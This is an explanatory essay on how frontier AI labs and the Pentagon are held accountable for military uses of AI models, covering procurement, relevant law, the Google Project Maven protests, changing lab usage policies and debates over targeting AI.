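# Accountability of Frontier AI Labs to Democratic Institutions in Military Contracts

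## What accountability means and how the US military buys AI

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models to the public, businesses and, increasingly, armed forces, above all the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes as a "secondary" designation. Early in 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented. The dispute is part of a more general problem of who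 can hold such a company accountable for what it sells to the military, and who can hold the military accountable for how it uses the product.

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters works on a secret network with no connection to the internet. She gives a commercial model a batch of drone images and intercepted messages and asks for the buildings most likely to hold weapons. An officer reads the list, and some of the buildings become targets. Afterwards, the analyst's superiors and the department's inspector general can find out what the model contributed. Members of the congressional defence committees can ask for a briefing, if they know there is something to ask about. The lab may well not know, because the records are on a network that it does not control and that few of its employees are cleared to use. Journalists have no direct way to find out, and neither does the owner of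 a building that the model picked wrongly.

The commander, the Secretary of Defense and the president can all stop the military from using a model, and Congress can refuse to fund it. Whether the lab can stop it is more contentious. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In practice, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company can no longer pull a deployed model on its own. The lab knows the most about how the model fails but sees the least of how it is used, and if agencies carry out the order, it cannot shut the model off without the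 government's approval.

### Accountability as a relationship

"Accountability" often serves as a loose word of praise, close to openness or good conduct. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens proposed something narrower and easier to test. For Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), it is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His definition yields four questions to put to any arrangement that claims to hold a lab, or the Pentagon, to account:

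1. Does the actor have to explain its conduct to this body, or does it explain only when it chooses to?
2. Can the body ask questions and get at information that the actor did not volunteer?
3. Can the body judge the conduct, and by what standard?
4. If the judgement is bad, can anything happen to the actor?

A lab that publishes a few paragraphs of its military contract on its website is being transparent, which helps because a forum needs facts to work with. But publication does not let the forum question the lab, and Bovens is firm that transparency alone is not accountability. Consultation is not accountability either. A company that advises Congress on a future law is helping to make policy, whereas accountability concerns what an actor has already done, although the prospect of having to explain itself later tends to influence an actor's conduct beforehand.

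Scholars have argued over the fourth question. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who want at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. But he defines "consequences" broadly. They can be informal, as when bad publicity ruined the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism. They can also come from someone other than the forum. An audit office, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, works in much the same way.

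Bovens wrote about officials and public agencies in the European Union, and his scheme fits private contractors less well. Officials owe the public an account because of the office they hold, but a company owes one only if something such as a contract, a statute, a subpoena or its own promise creates the duty. The hardest question about a lab is therefore often whether it owes an account at all.

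### From voters to contractors

Voters elect Congress, which writes the laws and grants the money, and the president, who commands the armed forces. The president appoints the Secretary of Defense with the Senate's consent. The Secretary's department employs contracting officers, who have the legal power to sign contracts for the government. They sign with companies, which may hire subcontractors. Everyone in this chain ought to explain their actions to those who gave them their authority. Courts and newspapers are outside the chain because they have delegated nothing to a lab or a general, but they can still serve as forums in Bovens's sense.

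In its June memorandum, the White House described the same structure as an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. Companies have a place in it only as suppliers. This is the main reason the government objects to a vendor's veto, and it is a strong one because vendors are not elected.

But elected officials can only judge what they are told about, and reporting on military AI is patchy. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. For the Pentagon cases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO's auditors had to work with defence officials to choose from a classified list of more than 200 activities. The June memorandum also provides for reports, but some of them do not go to Congress. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the president's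 AI policy, and an agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. Congress can also demand reports itself. For example, LawAI describes a report that a Pentagon steering committee must give Congress by 31 January 2027, covering among other things how the department will evaluate and govern advanced AI.

Public debate tends to conflate the lab's accountability for what it sells with the government's accountability for how it uses what it buys. In the example of the analyst's list of buildings, the lab is accountable if it knew that its model misreads images of that type and didn't say so. The government is accountable if the officer approved a strike without checking the site, and a better model would not have excused that. Either party can behave well while the other behaves badly. The two kinds of accountability are easy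 to confuse because a lab that restricts what its customers may do also influences the government's conduct. People who like such a restriction see it as a check on the military, but they less often ask to whom the company must explain how it uses that check.

### How a model reaches a military network

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and procedures. For frontier models, the Pentagon has relied on the "other transaction agreement", here called a prototype agreement. Congress created these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and the regulation generally does not apply to them. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave prototype agreements to four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to DefenseScoop, the announcement of OpenAI's agreement mentioned prototypes for "warfighting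 and enterprise domains" and an estimated completion date of July 2026, but included few other details.

Prototype agreements are attractive because they are faster to award and leave more room to bargain. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying innovation. Companies new to government work also worry about their intellectual property and about having to build special cost-accounting systems. Under a prototype agreement, contracting officials write whatever terms they think necessary to protect the government. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the drawbacks include weaker oversight of contractors' costs, and the Pentagon does not track the data that would show whether the agreements work as intended. For a question like the one about the analyst's list,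 the tailor-made terms probably matter more than the weaker cost oversight. An outsider can look up most of the clauses in a standard contract, but a prototype agreement has no standard text, so Congress or a reporter has to obtain the document itself.

Agencies can also order AI through existing contracts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ordering through an existing contract saves time, but the agency must accept terms that somebody else negotiated. Disaster-relief officials who used an existing contract told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Agencies also sometimes receive AI they did not ask for, as when the General Services Administration bought software for tracking maintenance and the vendor included a chatbot.

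Supplying a model on a classified network usually involves another company besides the lab. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft operate data centres cleared for classified work, and firms such as Palantir build the software that analysts use to query models. The government can therefore buy a lab's model as one component of another firm's product, under a contract with that firm. When something goes wrong, the Pentagon first questions the reseller, whose answers depend on what the lab has told it. The June memorandum partly covers these arrangements, because the order to terminate contracts also applies to subcontractors.

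However it acquires the model, the government normally gets a licence, meaning permission to use the software within a stated scope. Labs attach a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with the model, and they can write exceptions or extra conditions for a government customer. A lab can enforce the policy through the contract, for instance by suspending a customer who breaks the rules, or through its safety stack: the refusals it has trained into the model, the filters around the model and the monitoring of how people use it. Both methods work much better on the open internet than on a secret network, where no one at the company can see a breach and the lab can hardly suspend a customer for it.

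Since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to remove the lab's rules from the licence. On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. The June memorandum backed this requirement with the threat of termination. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as an order to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, but the wording is broader and vaguer, covering any repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the president's policy.

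### Why a lab is not quite an aircraft maker

A lab sells something closer to a continuing service than an aircraft manufacturer does. The air force tests an aircraft against a specification and then flies it for decades, and the manufacturer cannot stop it from flying a particular mission. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO studied in depth were for services, and officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. Models can become less reliable over time, which engineers call drift, and labs keep releasing new versions, so the government may be running a different version from the one it tested.

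Engineers train a model on examples and feedback, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, until it responds more or less as the company wants. That includes refusing certain requests. Unlike a missile, a model can therefore refuse a request during use, with no company employee present and perhaps none aware of it. The buyer has to discover such tendencies by testing because no blueprint shows them.

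The difference between AI labs and makers of conventional weapons is limited. Weapons makers also have leverage over the military: GAO found in earlier work that the Pentagon suffered lower readiness and higher upkeep costs on weapons for which it had not acquired the technical data rights. And a model on an isolated network changes only when someone with access installs a new version, which makes the lab's position more like an aircraft maker's. The June memorandum pushes in that direction. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further, arguing that the military should own the software that coordinates its unmanned weapons, so that "CEO-level decisions" cannot interrupt it, while private firms do the building. As the government takes more control, it becomes less fair to blame a lab for the outcome. If the government decides when to install updates,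 for example, it also becomes responsible for faults that an update would have fixed.

### The existing rules and who can change them

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only limits on the military are those set by law and binding policy. Some of those limits are very hard to change, but a single official can rewrite others.

| Rule | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures by the government | Two thirds of both houses of Congress plus three quarters of the states; courts decide what counts as a search |
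| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes, chiefly inside the United States, under a special court | Congress |
| Law of armed conflict | Whom and what armed forces may attack, and with what care for civilians | States, by treaty and long practice; the president needs two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty |
| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Intelligence collection outside the surveillance statute, much of it abroad | The president; Congress can override by statute |
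| Directive 3000.09 (2012, reissued 2023) | Design, review and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense; the president can order a change and Congress can override by statute |

The surveillance rules permit more than the table suggests. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but agencies can also buy personal data, such as phone location records, from commercial brokers, a gap that became central to the 2026 contracts. The 1978 statute, as later amended, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. When Congress wrote these laws, agencies had too few people to read everything they collected, which limited surveillance. A model that can read all of it removes that limit without breaking any rule. The June memorandum prohibits using AI for "unauthorized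 or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to the laws that already made such surveillance unlawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service". Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, because under its final clause it creates no enforceable rights. It also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security, which shows that a new administration can undo such a policy.

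The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. These duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever software they use. The Secretary cannot repeal them, though the Pentagon writes the manual on how American forces should interpret them.

Directive 3000.09 is the rule closest to the labs' concerns. As Lawfare explains, it determines when a highly autonomous system needs scrutiny beyond the usual process. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often misunderstand this. The directive's current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary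 can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A fixed definition would not suit every weapon, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves a human much less time to decide than one that hunts for vehicles. Still, a forum will struggle to judge conduct against a standard this vague, and writing it into a contract does not make it more precise.

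The directive's scope is a further difficulty. Its human-judgment requirement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but a system counts as autonomous only if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The model that ranked buildings for the analyst does not meet that test, because an officer made the choice, at least formally. CSIS wants the definition to cover targeting software as well as the drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would accept an update, but agrees that the meaning of "autonomous weapons" is disputed. The directive refers weapon builders to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it contains no testing protocols specific to AI.

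The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The government had published no update by late September, about three weeks after the deadline, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report that draws on the Washington Post. That month, at United Nations talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats had pressed to remove several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons, including human review of AI-selected targets before a strike. Some of the deleted passages resembled provisions of the 2023 directive. A Senate committee voted in June to write the human-judgment standard into law. Unless Congress enacts such a law, the Secretary can loosen the standard without a vote, and a lab that has agreed to any lawful use will also have agreed to the looser standard.

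## From the Google protests to lifted bans, 2018 to mid-2025

The leading labs at first restricted military use of their models. In 2018, protests by its employees led Google to promise not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. By mid-2025 both companies had dropped those rules, and Anthropic and Meta had made exceptions to theirs.

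### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made Google's part in it public in March 2018. It described software that finds up to 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles, and lets the department track people as they come and go from different places. Google supplied interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software. A company spokesperson said the system flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

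That description was accurate about the software but less accurate about its purpose. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, but they helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, told an audience, "It is not a weapons project." The drones that collected the video were unarmed. Yet the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, and the Pentagon told bidders that better bombing was one of the aims. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who started Maven, was more candid than Google. In Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*, he agreed that the work "might wind up with us taking a shot" and added that it could easily save lives.

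For the first few months, hardly anyone knew enough to question Google's work on Maven. Google won the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google used this arrangement to conceal its role. The Pentagon refused to name Maven's contractors or subcontractors. Many Google employees found out only in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. Executives then played down the contract as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

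By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Washington Times (2018). The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." It asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Nearly 4,000 employees had signed by May, and more than 4,000 by late June. About a dozen resigned. Some of them told Gizmodo (2018) that humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Others were angrier that executives no longer seemed to listen, and one employee said that Google should have dealt with the ethical questions before it signed the contract.

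Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the project to staff and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. On 1 June 2018, she told her division that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company. She made no promise about other military AI contracts.

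### What the staff won

Less than a week later Google published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
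- technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

It also listed military work that it meant to continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google's principles were narrower and may not even have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone video is to sort images, and people could disagree in good faith about whether it facilitates injury "directly". Google would settle such disagreements itself. By April 2024, its web page also included a warning below the four exclusions that "this list may evolve".

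Still, the principles affected at least one large decision. Wagner (2018) reported in *Google announces withdrawal from DoD’s JEDI cloud contract* that Google left the competition for JEDI, a cloud computing contract for the whole department, in October 2018 because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. The principles may not have been the only reason, since Google had no cloud product for secret data when the Maven story broke, while Amazon and Microsoft did.

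The employees were what Bovens calls a forum, and for a few months they were an effective one. They questioned executives face to face, judged the contract against the company's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", and could impose consequences by leaving or embarrassing the firm. But no legislature, court or audit office took part in the decision. Nobody outside Google had chosen the signatories, who answered to no one for their judgement, and the people the drones filmed had no say.

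Google's staff changed what their company did, but they did not stop Maven. The Center for Public Integrity found that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work, and Google helped with the transition, according to The Intercept (2019). The military could also have kept using TensorFlow, which was open source. Someone who thought Maven legitimate could still fairly object that a few thousand engineers had obstructed a programme of an elected government, but the objection is weaker because the military could continue without Google.

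When public officials criticised Google, it was over China. In December 2018 Pichai had to answer to Congress for Dragonfly, an experiment with a censored search engine for the Chinese market. The following March General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised the company before the Senate Armed Services Committee for working with Chinese partners, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. At a conference the previous November, he had complained about companies that did business in China but would not work for the US military.

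### The Pentagon's reply

Google's exit caused frustration and some anger inside the department. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," officials wrote in an internal memo of 28 June 2018, which the Center for Public Integrity obtained. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the military would use AI whatever Google decided. If the best engineers refused to help, he argued, the department would pay less capable people for a worse product, which might put troops in danger. Shanahan thought both sides should have talked openly about what they were doing, and he blamed much of the misunderstanding on Google's early reluctance to discuss its role in public.

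The department responded by creating a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Shanahan, with disaster response as its first big project. It also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel drawn largely from the technology industry, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board spent 15 months on them, held public meetings and sought out critics. But it was hardly independent of the dispute, since its chairman, Eric Schmidt, was Google's former chief executive and its members had advised on Maven.

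The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI ethics in February 2020. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for what the AI does. The department must try to minimise unintended bias. Relevant staff must understand how a system works, and its methods must be auditable. Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. People must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

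These rules are sensible for a program that labels trucks, but the requirement of well-defined uses is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which buyers want because nobody has to decide its uses in advance. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in war, worried about "ethics-washing" and told the Associated Press that the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. Shanahan answered that the breadth was deliberate, because specific restrictions would go out of date and constrain soldiers. He also said the principles were helping the department regain the industry's support.

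This process was more open than anything Google had done, and the principles at least bound the party that would use the technology. But the Pentagon still wrote the rules and judged whether it had followed them. Officials had also been discussing whether to tell weapons engineers more plainly that the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not ban autonomy. Few people noticed that the dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least for a time.

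### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta change their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, and the public learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

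OpenAI first said it had wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" document. In a later email, its spokesperson Niko Felix said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such projects. This is a good reason to make an exception for cyber defence, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban. Felix declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered every military use. OpenAI did not say who had made the decision or report consulting anyone outside the company.

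OpenAI's old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023 the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 military personnel seemed to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, still saw a change of principle. She said the earlier text ruled out a kind of activity, whereas the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". The Pentagon asked every lab for much the same thing two years later.

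Anthropic instead kept its general rules and made exceptions for chosen customers. Its policy of June 2024 prohibited users from designing or producing weapons and from using its model, Claude, to track people without their consent, including in "battlefield management applications". Two archived versions of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) have the same effective date, 6 June, but only one has a paragraph that lets the company tailor restrictions for certain government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The company's May announcement, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), did not mention government exceptions either, so Anthropic probably added the paragraph later without changing the date.

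Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publicised what it was doing. It announced in June that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic argued that such warnings would open "a window for diplomacy". Its bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

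Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, set out criteria for an exception that included an agency's legal authorities, its safeguards, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" over it. Anthropic was thus trying to tie its permission to public accountability, which is more than its competitors did. But this also meant that a private company was judging how democratically a government oversees its intelligence agencies. Anthropic did not promise to publish its assessments, and it named no outside body to check them.

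The new rules soon led to partnerships with defence companies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir agreed to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud, on systems that could hold information classified up to "secret". In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for customers on classified networks. It had trained these models to refuse less often when handling classified material.

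OpenAI said in December 2024 that it would work with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, on defences against hostile drones. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons, so the deal relied on a distinction between weapons and defensive systems. Suchman had predicted in January that the narrower wording would allow OpenAI to support military operations. She thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

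Also in November 2024, Meta changed its policy on military use of Llama, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Llama's terms of use prohibited military applications, but Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use the models. He gave competition with China as a main reason. Days earlier, news outlets had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Their work showed that the prohibition did little to prevent military use, since Meta can neither monitor nor switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. The exception made the most difference to American contractors, who want to avoid breaching a licence.

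### Google withdraws its pledge

Tiku and De Vynck noted in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that Google was by then an outlier among the leading developers. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its principles and dropped all four exclusions, including the one on weapons. Google's new *AI Principles* committed the company to "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Employees now had a description of how the company would make decisions rather than a list of what it would refuse to build.

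Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI work, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that, in a global competition for leadership, "democracies should lead in AI development". They pointed to frameworks that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published since 2018, but did not report asking any outside body about the change. They also did not mention weapons or say that Google had removed a list of exclusions. A spokesperson declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

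Opinion was divided. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on new technologies at the Pentagon, thought it made sense for the policy to "reflect the new reality". Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, saw it as proof of "the emptiness of Google's promises". Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the 2018 principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", according to VentureBeat.

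Irani judges the years in between too harshly. The pledge lasted more than six years and helped to keep Google out of the JEDI bidding. As Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) acknowledges, it also gave workers a text to cite when they objected to a project. The organisation argues more broadly that a company's self-imposed bans are no substitute for enforceable law, because the company can suddenly abandon them. The record supports this, since Google could drop the pledge without giving notice, holding a hearing or persuading anybody, and the people who had relied on it had no right that a court could enforce.

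The staff who had won that concession were also in a weaker position by then. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed a former employee who had resigned over Maven. The former employee said Google had responded to the protests by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had since made it harder to organise. Google went ahead with a new Pentagon deal in 2026 even though hundreds of employees objected.

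Even a negotiated promise may not last, because it protects outsiders only while at least one party wants to keep it. Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of Google's purchase of his company, DeepMind, ruled out any military or surveillance use of its technology. By 2025 neither party wanted to keep that promise, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who explained why Google was dropping its pledge.

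Anthropic's remaining restrictions had the same weakness, because a usage policy binds the customer but can be waived by the company that wrote it. Once a lab puts its restrictions into a government contract, the government has to agree to them and can demand that the lab remove them.

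## The arguments for and against military use of commercial models

By mid-2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all accepted military customers, and they differed mainly over which uses to refuse. Many outside critics and some of the companies' employees still reject military work altogether.

Google employees took that broader position in 2018, when they wrote that their company should not be in the business of war. Their objection does not depend on how well the software works. Someone who holds it would refuse to build even a flawless targeting system, and perhaps also a payroll system for the army. Objections to particular uses depend much more on what the models can do. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Anthropic opposes mass surveillance of Americans because it violates fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons because it considers the models too unreliable. A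 sufficiently reliable model would remove Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons, but better models also make mass surveillance easier and so more worrying.

### Rivals and arms races

Labs usually begin their case for military work with competition between countries. Google's executives wrote in 2025 that democracies should lead in AI, and Meta pointed to China when it opened its Llama models to defence agencies. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists two rivals, China and Russia, alongside Ukraine and Britain among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting. Ukraine is the hardest case for people who object to all military use, because a lab that refused to work with any military would also have to turn away a country defending itself against invasion.

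The best-documented American gains come from the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after Google left Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that combines data from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and documents. A user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people matched the most efficient targeting cell in American military history, which had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. On the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it could have hit before.

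Faster targeting does not necessarily win wars. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed in Iran even with AI. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. These criticisms limit the argument about keeping up with rivals but do not refute it, since an army could still lose a battle because its software was slower.

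Opponents reply that each purchase gives rival states a reason to buy more. States have sometimes slowed arms races by treaty, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why that would be difficult here. Even after signing an agreement, two countries could each let their own models help with military decisions, and no current method can verify that a model will not escalate catastrophically. Supporters can therefore argue that restraint by one side is risky when nobody can check a rival's model, while opponents can argue that it is also risky for both sides to rely on such models.

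The disagreement depends largely on whether rivals would hold back if the United States did, which is hard to know. The race argument is more convincing against haste than against buying AI at all, since the Pentagon could buy a model and still take its time testing it. But its leaders have been in a hurry. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that it was "imperative that we invest now" and ordered that Maven become a permanent programme in the budget. For 2027 the department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

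### Careful labs and elected governments

A lab that considers itself careful can argue that if it stays away, a less careful company will do the work. Events support the prediction that another company will step in. Palantir took over Maven from Google, and CSIS reports that SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI and Google all agreed to supply their technology for classified networks after Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down in 2026. But replacement can be slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily start using other models because integrating them into classified systems takes so much work.

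There is much less evidence that a careful lab makes the work safer. Claude was the language model inside Maven during the Iran campaign, but the published accounts do not show that Anthropic's care changed the choice of any target. It may have done so unnoticed, for instance if Claude's output indicated uncertainty where another model's would have been a guess. A company can also use this argument to defend any contract if it can imagine a worse supplier.

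Another argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how force is used. If an army needs a company's permission for an operation, the company has some control over defence policy, and even people who agree with one company's conditions should worry about what conditions the next one will set. This is a good reason for governments to control how they use force, but it does not settle whether a company must sell them its models for every lawful use, which became the central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The argument also assumes that voters can find out what their government has done.

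### Precision and error

Supporters also expect better analysis to make force more precise. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before the project, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data should leave people more time to check targets. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

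The CSIS figures, however, mostly measure speed and staffing rather than accuracy. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell below 30% in bad conditions. These numbers concern image recognition rather than language models, and the software has probably improved since. They also compare software with people, although the military uses the two together. A person who checks each detection can catch mistakes, and the software can flag objects in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

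Civilians' main concern is whether fewer of them die. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not prove that AI caused it, because some campaigns involve much heavier bombing than others. The same caution applies to Arquilla's count for Iran, where air strikes hit 10 hospitals and nearly two dozen schools, in addition to the school hit on the first day. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish error rates for comparable strikes with and without the software.

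More accurate targeting could still leave civilians worse off if the number of strikes grows faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a force attacks 100 targets a day and chooses two of them wrongly. If software lets it attack 1,000 a day and halves the error rate to 1%, it makes ten mistakes a day instead of two. Supporters can answer that a faster campaign may end sooner, but that depends on the war, and nobody can promise it when buying the software.

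### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The military used it anyway, and had reportedly used it in the January operation in Venezuela too. Most public information about Claude's tasks comes from unnamed sources.

Officials have been more open about AI in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials described Maven as a way to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

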